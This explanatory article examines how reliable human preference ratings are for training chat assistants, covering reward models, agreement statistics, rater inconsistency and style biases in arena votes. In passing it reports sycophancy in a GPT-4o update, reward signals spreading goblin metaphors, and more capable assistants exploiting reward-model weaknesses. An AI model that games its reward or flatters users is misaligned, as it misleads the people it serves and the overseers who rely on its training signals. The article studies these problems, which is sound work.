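# How reliable human preference ratings are as a measure of chat assistant quality

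## How people's ratings are used to train chat assistants

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model that a developer has trained to answer people's requests. The model first learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text. This makes it fluent and gives it a good deal of knowledge, but it will continue a rant as readily as it answers a question. The developer then trains it further on examples of good answers and on judgements of its own responses. Many of these judgements come from people who read two responses to the same request and pick the one they think is better.

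Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such choices to train a model. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes it as the dominant technique for correcting the harmful or biased speech that a model picks up from its training text. A rater is anyone who scores a response or picks the better of two, whether a paid worker, an expert or an ordinary user, and a preference rating is the rater's judgement of overall quality. If raters overlook invented facts or enjoy flattery, the training can teach an assistant used by millions of people to invent facts and flatter. Unreliable answers are also a long-standing concern outside AI. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on sixty years of behavioural research in which people answered survey questions without having a settled opinion on them.

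### One comparison, step by step

Suppose a user asks whether vitamin C prevents colds, and the model writes two responses for a rater to choose between. Response A says that it doesn't for most people, though taking it regularly may shorten a cold a little. Response B warmly and confidently says yes, citing a large university trial that never took place.

The design of the rating interface limits what raters can record. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), compares several designs. An eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early versions of Claude forced raters to favor one response, while the five-point scale typical of Arena, a public website for comparing models, allows ties. Most developers then reduce each rating to one chosen and one rejected response, so slight and strong preferences often count the same.

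People cannot read every practice response that training calls for. The developer therefore uses the ratings to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which response raters would pick. Its classic form rests on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response gets a single number, its reward r, and

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

The predicted preference depends only on the gap between the two rewards, so adding ten to both doesn't change it. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) gives the same relation in another form, with the gap equal to the log-odds of the preference. For a 75% preference, the left side is 0.75, so 1 + exp(−gap) = 4/3, exp(−gap) = 1/3, and the gap is ln 3, about 1.10. An even split gives a gap of zero, and a nine-to-one split gives ln 9, about 2.20. So if three in four raters choose the vitamin answer with the invented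 trial, the reward model learns to score it about 1.10 above the accurate one.

That 75% could arise in several ways. Every rater might mildly prefer response B. Three quarters of them might always choose it and the rest never. Or half might always choose it while the other half have no view and choose at random. The formula yields the same gap in each case. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, treats the task as inferring one hidden reward from noisy and possibly varied preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a real but weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. They object to treating such a preference the same as random choices, or as choices that depend on which response appeared first.

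In the last step, optimization, the assistant writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring responses become more likely. NVIDIA describes this step in unusual detail in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). Its reward model is a newer, generative kind that writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, then gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and the pair a ranking from 1 to 6. NVIDIA trained it by penalizing the distance between these numbers and the ones in its preference data. The assistant then wrote 16 responses to each prompt. Comparing every pair would have taken 120 comparisons, so NVIDIA arranged the responses in a circle and had the reward model compare each with its neighbour. It ran each comparison in both orders because a judge may favour whichever response comes first.

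This reward model depends on raters as much as one that uses the Bradley–Terry formula, because its training treats their recorded scores as correct. Direct preference optimization depends on raters just as much, because it trains the assistant directly on the chosen and rejected responses, without a reward model.

Optimization can turn a small bias in the reward into a large change in a model's behavior. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the frequent goblin and gremlin metaphors in the company's models to a reward signal meant only to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that signal scored outputs with the creature words higher than outputs to the same problem without them. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and the metaphors spread to responses where the personality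 was switched off. A slight, unnoticed bias among human raters enters training at the same point, although the signal in this case was not a set of human votes.

### Paid comparisons, arena votes and thumbs

The word "feedback" covers at least three activities, which differ in who judges and in what that person has in view.

For paid comparisons, a developer hires workers, usually through a vendor, and gives them written instructions to follow. According to Lambert, a typical contract costs around $500,000, and the buyer throws out much of the first batches while the two sides work out what they want. The instructions are pages long, and developers almost never publish them. OpenAI published one set in 2022 and later deleted it, but Lambert recovered a copy. Paid raters can take time and look things up if the contract pays for it, but they did not ask the question and will never act on the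 answer.

Arena votes come from members of the public, who type their own prompt and choose between responses from two models. They know what they wanted, but they have no instructions and no one checks their work. Arena collects the votes to rank models on a leaderboard, but developers also train on them. NVIDIA's preference data for *Nemotron 3 Nano* combined its own HelpSteer3 collection, part of a public set of Arena votes, and synthetic safety examples. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses this mix, so any peculiarity that the voters share can affect several models.

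A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates one response on its own. The user cannot know whether a better answer was available, and only users who feel moved to click provide ratings. A rating can also make a conversation available for training when it would otherwise be excluded. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, this applies to the entire conversation when a user who has opted out of training submits a thumbs rating. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* contains a similar exception for business customers, whose chats the company otherwise excludes from training by default.

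OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal in training. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please. The company also uses ratings to decide whether to release a model. It gives the candidate to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use.

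### How much ratings still count

Developers now prefer to use a program to check answers wherever one can. For *Nemotron 3 Nano*, NVIDIA ran unit tests on code, compared outputs with a required format, and inspected databases after the model used its tools. For instructions too subtle for a program to check, it used an LLM judge, a language model that rates answers in place of a person. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA calls learning from such checkable rewards the primary stage of reinforcement learning. RLHF follows as a separate stage to improve instruction-following, robustness and "overall interaction quality".

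NVIDIA's most recent report, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026), describes using ratings in training. NVIDIA trained several specialist versions of the larger model, then taught a single student model to imitate them. One specialist, the alignment teacher, learned primarily through RLHF, using data that included newly collected preferences. It handled 20% of the prompts in the first stage of imitation and 30% in the second, which focused on chat quality. These percentages cover only one late phase, so they don't measure the share of human judgement in the training as a whole.

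Ratings can also affect training indirectly. The final stage of *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, used 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons, but not the human choices. A ready-made reward model supplied all the scores. The developers excluded instruction-following and agentic prompts from this stage because the reward model did not reliably detect whether a response met complex constraints. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports a similar limit. NVIDIA observed that assistants increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model as they grow more capable, especially when the reward model is smaller or weaker than the assistant.

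Developers often combine human ratings with written rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good response. A reward model scored NVIDIA's alignment teacher on separate rubrics, and the teacher's reward was the average of those scores. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) derives the rubrics themselves from people's choices between research reports. General rubrics that people had written in advance predicted those choices at close to chance, while rubrics trained on preferences and fitted to each question reached about 65% accuracy. The general rubrics may have been poor, or people may choose reports for reasons they would not write into a rubric. In the second case, a rubric trained to predict the choices will reflect those reasons too.

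The companies behind the most widely used assistants disclose far less. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, confirms that the company uses crowd workers for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It describes the aim of post-training as behaviour in line with the values in Claude's constitution, which Anthropic wrote, and gives no proportions. OpenAI lists information from users, human trainers and researchers among the training data for GPT-5.6. For its successor, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) lists interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, data from vendors and experienced professionals, and synthetic data, but has no separate entry for preference ratings. The training section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, from the same month, describes reinforcement learning for reasoning and does not mention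 human ratings.

That silence is weak evidence that OpenAI has stopped using them, since neither document is meant to describe the reward signals. In publicly available training recipes, automatic checks now provide most of the training signal for mathematics, code and tool use. Ratings, and reward models trained on them, still guide training on tone, emphasis and open-ended advice. Persuasive but unsupported writing does harm in these areas because no unit test will catch it.

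### Three meanings of quality

"Better" can mean that a response pleases the reader now, that it is accurate, or that it serves the reader later. The confident vitamin answer may please the reader most, but it is false. Even a response with every fact right can please the reader now and serve them poorly later. A student who asks for a finished problem set may be happy with a correct one and fail the exam a week later. Someone who shows an assistant a weak business plan may prefer praise at the time but would have been better off hearing the objections.

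Raters choose within minutes of reading, so their choices are best at measuring which answers they like. Their choices measure accuracy to the extent that they know the subject or check the claims. They hardly measure whether an answer proves useful later, because raters don't wait to find out. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness and whether users like an answer as separate considerations in setting rewards, which would be unnecessary if the three always coincided.

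Raters can interpret the same word in their instructions differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another, and actionable to a third. What looks like a difference in taste may therefore come from raters answering different questions.

### Reliability, validity and shared error

Reliability is the degree to which repeated ratings, by the same person or by different people, give the same result. Validity is the degree to which a rating measures what it is meant to measure, here the quality of the response. Raters who always picked the longer of two responses would agree perfectly, but their ratings would be valid only to the extent that longer responses were better. A rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" is a milder example of the same problem. Ghafouri and colleagues note that repeating the question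 will never expose this mismatch, because the rater's answers stay consistent.

The usual way to reduce the effect of careless ratings is to have more people rate the same responses. This works when their errors are random. Suppose each rater identifies the better response 70% of the time, independently of the others. The majority of three raters is right when all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) or exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), which happens 78% of the time. With eleven raters, the majority is right about 92% of the time.

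Suppose the worse response has a feature that appeals to nearly everyone, such as an invented trial, so that each rater is right only 40% of the time. If the raters' errors are still independent apart from this shared influence, a majority vote of three raters is right 35% of the time and a majority vote of eleven about 25%, so adding raters makes the wrong verdict more likely.

A reward model's scores depend on whether raters choose the better response more or less than half the time. If they choose it 70% of the time, a Bradley–Terry model scores it higher by ln(7/3), or about 0.85. This gap is smaller than it would be with perfect raters, but it still favours the better response. If they choose it only 40% of the time, the worse response scores higher by ln(3/2), or about 0.41. More data will estimate this gap more precisely without changing its sign, and optimization will push the assistant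 towards the flaw that makes the response worse.

Agreement between raters does not show whether they are mostly right or mostly wrong. Two independent raters who are each right 70% of the time agree on 58% of pairs (0.7² + 0.3²), and so do two who are each right 30% of the time. Overall accuracy can also mislead. Raters who are right 70% of the time on average may be right 73% of the time on nine comparisons in ten, but only 40% of the time on the tenth, where one response has a flaw that appeals to raters.

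Ghafouri and colleagues say that averaging ratings can be trusted to recover a real signal when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, hold stable views about it, and use an interface that does not distort their answers. They think many ordinary comparisons, where one response is clearly better, plausibly meet these conditions, but they doubt that contested and value-laden judgements do.

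### How a flaw goes unpunished

When a rater picks the vitamin answer with the invented trial, one of three things may have happened.

A rater may not notice that a response cites a trial that never took place, because an invented trial looks the same on the page as a real one and checking means looking elsewhere. If the rater believes the citation, it makes the response more attractive and earns it a reward. Giving raters more time or search tools, or using expert raters, might help.

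The rater may also have noticed the invented source and not minded. Someone who thinks the reference is unimportant, or that the advice is harmless either way, may see no reason to mark the response down. More time would not change this rater's judgment, but clearer instructions might, if the developer cares more about invented sources than the rater does.

The rater may also have minded the invented trial but valued something else more. Suppose the trial lowers the response's reward by 0.5, while its warmth and clarity raise it by 1.6. The response then scores 1.1 higher than the alternative, and about three in four raters choose it, even though all of them count the fabrication against it. A single overall choice doesn't record that objection. To capture it, the developer would have to ask about accuracy separately and then decide how much weight to give the answer.

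## How often raters agree with each other and with themselves

A developer can test whether raters are reliable without knowing which response is better, by giving the same comparison to several people, or to one person twice, and counting how often the answers match. Some answers will match by chance, so the count needs to be corrected for that.

### Percentage agreement, kappa and alpha

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. When there are only two possible answers, chance alone produces high agreement, since two people tossing coins will agree on half of all comparisons on average.

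Cohen's kappa removes the part that coin tossing would explain:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters compare 100 pairs of responses and agree on 72, and each picks response A half the time. By chance, they would both pick A on 25% of pairs and both pick B on another 25%, so chance agreement is 0.50. Kappa is then (0.72 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.44, which means the raters achieved 44% of the possible improvement over chance agreement.

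Kappa depends on how often raters give each answer. If both raters picked A 80% of the time, chance agreement would be 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and an observed agreement of 72% would give a kappa of only 0.13. This is a serious problem with rare labels. Cohen's kappa compares two raters, and Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

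Observed disagreement is the average difference between two ratings of the same item. Expected disagreement is the average difference between two ratings drawn at random from the whole collection. In the example these are 0.28 and just over 0.50, so alpha is also 0.44. The two measures usually give similar values on simple labels. *DeepSurvey* (2026) notes that alpha and Fleiss' kappa nearly coincide for choices of A, B or tie when no ratings are missing. But alpha is more flexible because it can handle more than two raters and missing ratings, which are the reasons *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of automatic essay scoring, gives for using it. Alpha can also count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

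### Agreement between raters

For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people judged the same 120 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. The researchers dropped one person, who agreed with the rest less (0.49) than they agreed among themselves (0.56). The remaining five reached an alpha of 0.47. In 63% of the cases where two raters differed, one saw a tie and the other saw a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed well, with a mean kappa of 0.68, though these pairs were presumably easier to judge. An interface that forbids ties would also make raters pick a winner for pairs they consider tied.

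Other recent comparisons give similar or somewhat higher figures. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters judged each of 400 pairs of replies in dementia-care dialogues, and their agreement was 0.52 by Fleiss' kappa and 0.59 by alpha. In *TaP* (2025), raters who could choose A, B or a tie agreed on nearly 80% of 300 pairs, above the 60–75% range the paper uses for comparison. Agreement of 80% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.60 if raters hardly ever choose a tie and 0.70 if they use all three answers equally.

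Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) describe their raters in unusual detail in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, although the raters graded search results, not chat responses. They hired 46 contractors at $35 an hour, each with at least a bachelor's degree in the subject. The contractors answered four questions about every document, such as whether it directly answered the query, and their answers set a grade from 0 to 4. Alpha for a single grade was 0.571, below the level Krippendorff treats as reliable. Schmidt and colleagues then worked out which of two search systems each contractor's grades favoured. Pairs of contractors favoured the same system in 72.1% of cases, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.421, close to the worked example. The contractors did not choose between the systems directly, so these results are only loosely comparable to preference ratings. But carelessness can't explain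 much of the disagreement, because the questions were specific, the raters knew the subject, and a separate team ran attention checks.

Agreement is sometimes much higher. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 responses, and the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.967. Agreement depends on the responses as well as on the raters. Almost anyone will give similar ratings to a set in which half the responses are excellent and half are gibberish, but the same people will disagree about two competent answers from similar models.

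Early agreement figures for RLHF are mostly of historical interest because the responses came from much weaker models. Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) cites 63% agreement between researchers and raters for Anthropic's 2022 HH-RLHF dataset. When Wu asked 50 new people to judge pairs from that dataset, they matched the original labels only 56.1% of the time. If both responses win equally often, these percentages correspond to kappas of 0.26 and 0.12.

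### Why averages can be dependable

Schmidt and colleagues report an alpha of 0.571 for one contractor's grade, but a reliability of 0.802 for the average grade of a panel. The improvement is mostly arithmetic. Treat 0.571 as the share of the variation in grades that comes from real differences between documents, which leaves 0.429 for the quirks of individual raters. Averaging three raters keeps the first part and divides the second by three, to 0.143. The share that reflects the documents is then 0.571 / (0.571 + 0.143), or 0.80. In general, for k raters with single-rating reliability r,

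reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With enough ratings, even unreliable individual judgements give a stable average, an effect psychologists describe with the Spearman–Brown formula. *LLMAdBench* (2026) is a benchmark built on people's preferences about how a chat assistant should place advertisements in its responses. The paper repeatedly split the ratings into random halves and estimated the preferences from each half. The reliability of these estimates was 0.975 when the interface labelled the advertisements and 0.966 when it didn't.

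The formula assumes that raters' errors are independent, so averaging more ratings doesn't remove an error they all share. It also assumes that several people rate the same item. Wu points out that standard RLHF treats one rating per pair as enough. A reward model then has to average across different pairs that share a feature. This should work well for a feature such as length, which varies in nearly every comparison, but badly for a misquoted source, which may appear in only a handful.

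### When the same person judges twice

Having raters repeat a comparison helps show whether they disagree with each other only through random slips. If so, each rater will contradict their own earlier choices about as often as they contradict other people. Raters who agree with themselves much more than with others have stable differences.

Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) returned after three days to judge the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. The conditions favoured consistency because participants were choosing which answer they would rather receive to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. They preferred the same response both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68.0%. The rate was 73.9% when their first preference was strong and 58.6% when it was slight. A second verdict of "about the same" counted as a mismatch, so not all of the other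 32% were reversals.

Seventy-five comparisons from ten people is a small sample, so the margin of error on the 68% is at least ten points either way, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. The researchers nevertheless used only the strong preferences to build and test their reward model.

Raters can also be consistent with themselves and still disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two responses were, then scored some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. Each rater's scores were stable, but agreement between raters (alpha) was 0.606 for similarity of form and only 0.329 for similarity of meaning. The raters seem to have had settled but different ideas of what counts as the same meaning, and "helpful" is at least as open to interpretation.

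Wu tested whether raters would notice if their choice was switched. The 50 participants compared pairs of responses and then explained each choice on a new page. On four trials per person, that page showed the response they had rejected, labeled as their selection. Participants detected only 9% of the 200 swaps. One rater had picked an answer that explained Lucifer's name through the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which said that Lucifer is itself a planet, the rater praised it as "specific and accurate".

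The experiment is stronger evidence that people will sincerely give reasons for a choice they never made than that 91% of preference ratings are meaningless. The page showed one response without its A or B label, and a person can choose between two unfamiliar texts for a good reason and then forget which one they chose. Some of the written explanations fitted the original choice better than the swapped one.

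### Different scores for the same exchange

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for raters contradicting themselves in two existing datasets. The first is *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with 21 models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants scored every answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a number from 1 to 100 but didn't display it. The second is *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people scored the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100, without seeing any responses to them.

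Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of prompts that had similar meanings and had been scored by the same person. They called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in each dataset. They found that 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent in PRISM and 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

The paper also reports that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 19.9%. The 56.4% seems to come from the much larger pool in a robustness check, which included 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold and found 54.9% of them inconsistent.

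A good rater should score the responses to two similar prompts differently if they differ in quality, as they may. This objection is strong for the larger PRISM pool, where participants scored several models' answers to the same message. Pairing those answers would treat a rater's ability to tell better answers from worse ones as inconsistency.

The objection also rules out about half of the 136 pairs as evidence of inconsistency. All but one had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses. The objection doesn't apply to those 65, because the same person gave the same words scores at least 15 points apart. The paper doesn't give the number of identical exchanges that people scored consistently, so readers can't calculate an exact error rate, but it must be at least 65 in 683, or 9.5%. In the 44 cases where the model was also the same, the scores differed by an average of 35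 points. Context may justify a few of these differences, since "You're welcome" can deserve a lower score at the end of a useless conversation.

The paired prompts in PluriHarms may not all have been equivalent. The 673 observations come from only seven pairs, and according to the researchers' own analysis, one prompt was more harmful than the other in four of them. In about 106 of the 240 flagged cases, the rater gave a clearly higher score to the prompt that the researchers also considered more harmful.

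The three pairs they judged equivalent are a fairer test. A rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of these observations and by 16 to 30 points in another 12.5%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. But raters scored the first version 15 points higher on average. Many may have found its wording more alarming, which would be a systematic effect rather than random error.

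#### Missing, improvised and misread preferences

Political scientists call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. In 1964 Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political question, asked at different times, were almost unrelated, and concluded that many of them had no view to report. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 identical PRISM cases as non-attitudes. One participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. It's hard to imagine what opinion of a greeting would produce those scores, but participants had to give a score whether or not they had an opinion.

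They classify another 14 cases as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. In one case, a model declined to say whether Kanye West was a good role model, and the same person scored its answer 87 one time and 54 another. A rater could reasonably see the reply as balanced or evasive. Four other cases looked like inattention, such as a score of 91 for a response that only repeated the user's message. The last case looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

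The researchers classified the inconsistencies by judging which exchanges could plausibly support a preference, so their result that all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar small talk were non-attitudes largely follows from that judgment. The distinction still matters for training because random scores for greetings mostly add noise, while a preference shaped by the wording or order of the options can bias a reward model in a consistent direction.

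Different readings of "helpful" would not show up in this analysis at all, since each rater can apply their own reading consistently.

#### What filtering changes

The paper claims that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. It measured inconsistency by comparing how much each person's scores varied among prompts on the same theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with how much they varied within random groups of prompts that person had scored. It did not use repeated or equivalent prompts. A careful rater's scores could vary a good deal by this measure, since some prompts about self-harm are dangerous and others are not.

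Ghafouri and colleagues then simulated panels of five raters and took a majority vote, with 50 as the line between harmful and harmless. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels drawn from the more consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and panels drawn from the less consistent half did so on 11 (7.3%). The headline figure looks like the sum of these percentages, but filtering out the less consistent raters seems to change only about 11% of verdicts. Some of those verdicts would probably change with any random half of the raters, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts.

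The more consistent half of the raters was also more severe, scoring prompts 13.2 points higher on average. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half that amount. This is the more worrying result, because a filter meant to improve reliability would also make the panel stricter. Whether a stricter panel would be better depends on which half was right about harm, and we can't tell that from how consistent the raters were.

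### When disagreement carries information

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that when raters disagree, the problem is often that they were asked to choose one winner. For example, a person might accept as the date of Malaysia's independence either 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. A reward that favours one date treats the other as worse, even if most people would accept both.

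Twenty Malaysian participants judged answers to 107 prompts on topics such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three answers, and three participants marked each answer acceptable or not. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to most of their raters, so picking a single winner would discard an answer with majority support.

Unrelated votes could produce almost the same result as the observed 79%. Participants approved 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. If each judgement were independent and had a 65% chance of approval, an answer would get at least two of three votes 72% of the time, and at least two of the three answers would do so on 80% of prompts. Participants unanimously approved two or more answers on 21.5% of prompts, compared with about 18% under the same assumption. The counts alone are therefore poor evidence of shared cultural viewpoints,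 though the written reasons sometimes suggest them.

Participants accepted more than one answer in 70% of cases. If the interface had required a single choice, they would have had to choose between answers they found acceptable, and two participants could easily have chosen differently. This may explain many of the disagreements over ties in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*. Such disagreements lower kappa, but they don't show that anyone misjudged an answer.

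Disagreement among experts can be greater. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists score 360 responses that four language models wrote to invented mental-health messages. After a 90-minute session to align their standards, the psychiatrists rated every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including correctness, empathy and potential harm.

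Jafari and colleagues measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between responses. The correlation for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the factors, and values below 0.40 count as poor. With all factors pooled it was 0.269, and averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised it to 0.525. Reaching 0.80 would take about 11 psychiatrists by the Spearman–Brown formula, or about 42 for the least reliable factor.

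Psychiatrists disagreed when rating how well responses set boundaries and explained the limits of AI. One gave 92% of the responses a 2, while another spread scores over 3, 4 and 5. The first gave a 2 to 96% of the responses that the second gave a 4. In interviews, the first psychiatrist said they gave high marks only when a response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The second was satisfied if a response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

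Alpha for this factor was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues describe as disagreement worse than chance. Alpha can be negative even when raters don't reverse each other's rankings. If one person gives every response a 4 and another gives every response a 2, alpha is close to −1, because their ratings of the same response always differ, while two ratings drawn at random from the whole set match half the time. Differences in strictness account for much of the poor agreement here. They would matter less if the psychiatrists chose between two responses, since a strict and a lenient judge can prefer the same one. The psychiatrists would still disagree if one response included the reminder and the other was warmer.

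### Telling error from values

When raters disagree about something a fact could settle, at least one of them is wrong. For example, a rater who rewards a reply for citing a vitamin trial that never took place has made a mistake, even if they sincerely prefer that reply. It is also an error to reverse a score without new information, or to praise a reply that only repeats the question.

Disagreements that come from differences in values should persist when the person judges again, follow a standard the person can state, and remain after raters agree on the facts. Wu's experiment is a reason not to rely on stated reasons alone, but the strict psychiatrist's account is more convincing than most because it matches hundreds of scores given before the interview. A developer could still remove some of this disagreement by specifying in the rubric whether a response must identify itself as AI. The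 psychiatrists might then give similar scores while still disagreeing about whether the rule is a good one.

Researchers can't easily estimate how much disagreement comes from values by looking at who the raters are. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm scores, while raters who were male, liberal or more educated gave lower ones. These and other measured traits explained 2.3% of the variation in scores, and 6.9% when the analysis included interactions between traits. They note that most of the variation lies between prompts, which limits how much any trait could explain, but the figures still give little support to the idea that raters' backgrounds account for most disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues found no traits that predicted which raters would be inconsistent, so developers can't easily screen those raters out.

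High agreement doesn't prove that raters are right, since they can agree on the worse response. A model that agrees with itself can also be wrong. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), a language model assessing research papers repeated its own judgements more reliably than people repeated theirs, but the researchers warned that it might be repeating the same bias each time.

Raising agreement can make ratings less valid. A common way to raise agreement is to remove the rater who disagrees with everyone else. That rater may be careless, but they may also be the only one who looked up a convincing but false citation in the response.

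## What raters reward in large collections of comparisons

Large collections of ratings provide some evidence of what raters respond to, which agreement figures don't show. If the longer response wins 60% of a hundred thousand comparisons, something about longer responses appeals to raters, although it may not be their length.

### Estimating the weight of a feature

Analysts mostly use regression to estimate what raters reward. They measure features of every response, such as its word count or the number of phrases in bold, and take the difference between the responses in each comparison. The regression finds the weights for these differences that together best predict the ratings. Analysts usually report each weight per standard deviation, roughly a typical difference in that feature, so that they can compare the weight for word count with the weight for bold phrases.

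Features of responses tend to occur together, so analysts need to estimate their weights together. Suppose bold text doesn't sway raters, but longer responses win more often and usually contain bold. In a regression on bold alone, bold will appear to win votes. If the regression also includes length, it compares responses of equal length, and the weight on bold falls to about zero. Analysts can't make this correction for a feature they haven't measured. If accurate responses tend to be longer and no one has checked accuracy, part of the reward for accuracy will look like a reward for length.

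### How style control changes a ranking

Leaderboards such as Arena's use the Bradley–Terry formula, with r now standing for the strength of a whole model. Style control adds a term for presentation:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB + w × d)))

Here d is the difference between the two responses in some feature, such as length, and w is the weight that voters appear to give that feature. If there are several features, each has its own term.

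Suppose a wordy model and a terse model meet in 1,000 comparisons:

| | Comparisons | Wins for the wordy model |
|---|---|---|
| Wordy model's response is longer | 800 | 480 (60%) |
| Responses are equally long | 200 | 90 (45%) |
| All | 1,000 | 570 (57%) |

Without the style term, the wordy model's 57% win rate gives it a lead of ln(0.57/0.43), or 0.28. To add the term, let d be 1 when the wordy model's response is longer and 0 when the lengths match. The wordy model wins 45% of the 200 equal-length comparisons, so the gap in strength is ln(0.45/0.55), or −0.20. It wins 60% of the other 800, so −0.20 + w must equal ln(0.60/0.40), or 0.41, which makes w, the coefficient on d, 0.61. On the usual leaderboard scale, where a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds, the wordy model goes from 49 points ahead of the terse model to 35 behind.

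This arithmetic doesn't show which ranking is right. The longer responses may have won because they included a step that the terse model left out. If so, the adjustment removes wins that reflected better answers. The 200 equal-length comparisons may also be unusual. If the wordy model gives brief answers only on subjects where it is weak, its 45% in those comparisons is a poor guide to how it would do elsewhere with shorter answers.

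In August 2024, Chatbot Arena (now Arena) introduced style control, which adjusts model rankings for the length and formatting of responses. *Does style matter?*, by LMSYS, the group that ran the site, explains the method. It divides each difference between two responses by their total, so 20 words against 40 counts as a large difference and 500 against 520 as a small one. Length had a weight of 0.249, while lists, headers and bold had weights between 0.019 and 0.031. When LMSYS left length out, the three formatting weights rose to between 0.044 and 0.111, which suggests that much of the apparent reward for formatting was due to length or something that comes with it. After adjusting for both length and formatting, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. These models are out of date, but arenas still use the method. LMSYS warned that length may accompany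 real quality, for example when a response explains its reasoning, and planned randomized trials to find out.

### Bold text and varied vocabulary in French votes

The largest recent analysis of this kind uses votes from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government runs. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that visitors need no account, receive no payment and can ask whatever they like, and that many come from schools and universities. They call the resulting leaderboard indicative rather than definitive.

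Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 French votes that picked a winner. They reconstructed the text on screen at the moment of each vote, since some users continued the conversation afterwards. Considered alone, an increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 27.0% higher odds of winning. This fell to 19.0% after controlling for headers, lists, emoji and code blocks, and to 11.0% after also controlling for length and language measures. In that last regression, the figure for length was 8.3%, and lists no longer had a detectable effect. Varied vocabulary had the largest clearly interpretable association, at 16.8%. It was measured as the share of different words in each stretch of 50, which hardly depends on length. This association could reflect better writing, or only more technical and specific subject matter.

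These advantages are small in a single vote. An 11% increase in the odds raises an even chance of winning to 52.6%. Adding length and language to the formatting model raised the share of votes it classified correctly from 63.5% to 64.2%. But a model that always uses a lot of bold has the advantage in every comparison, and many models on a leaderboard have similar scores, so small advantages can change their ranks. The full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by ten places or more. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, switching on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

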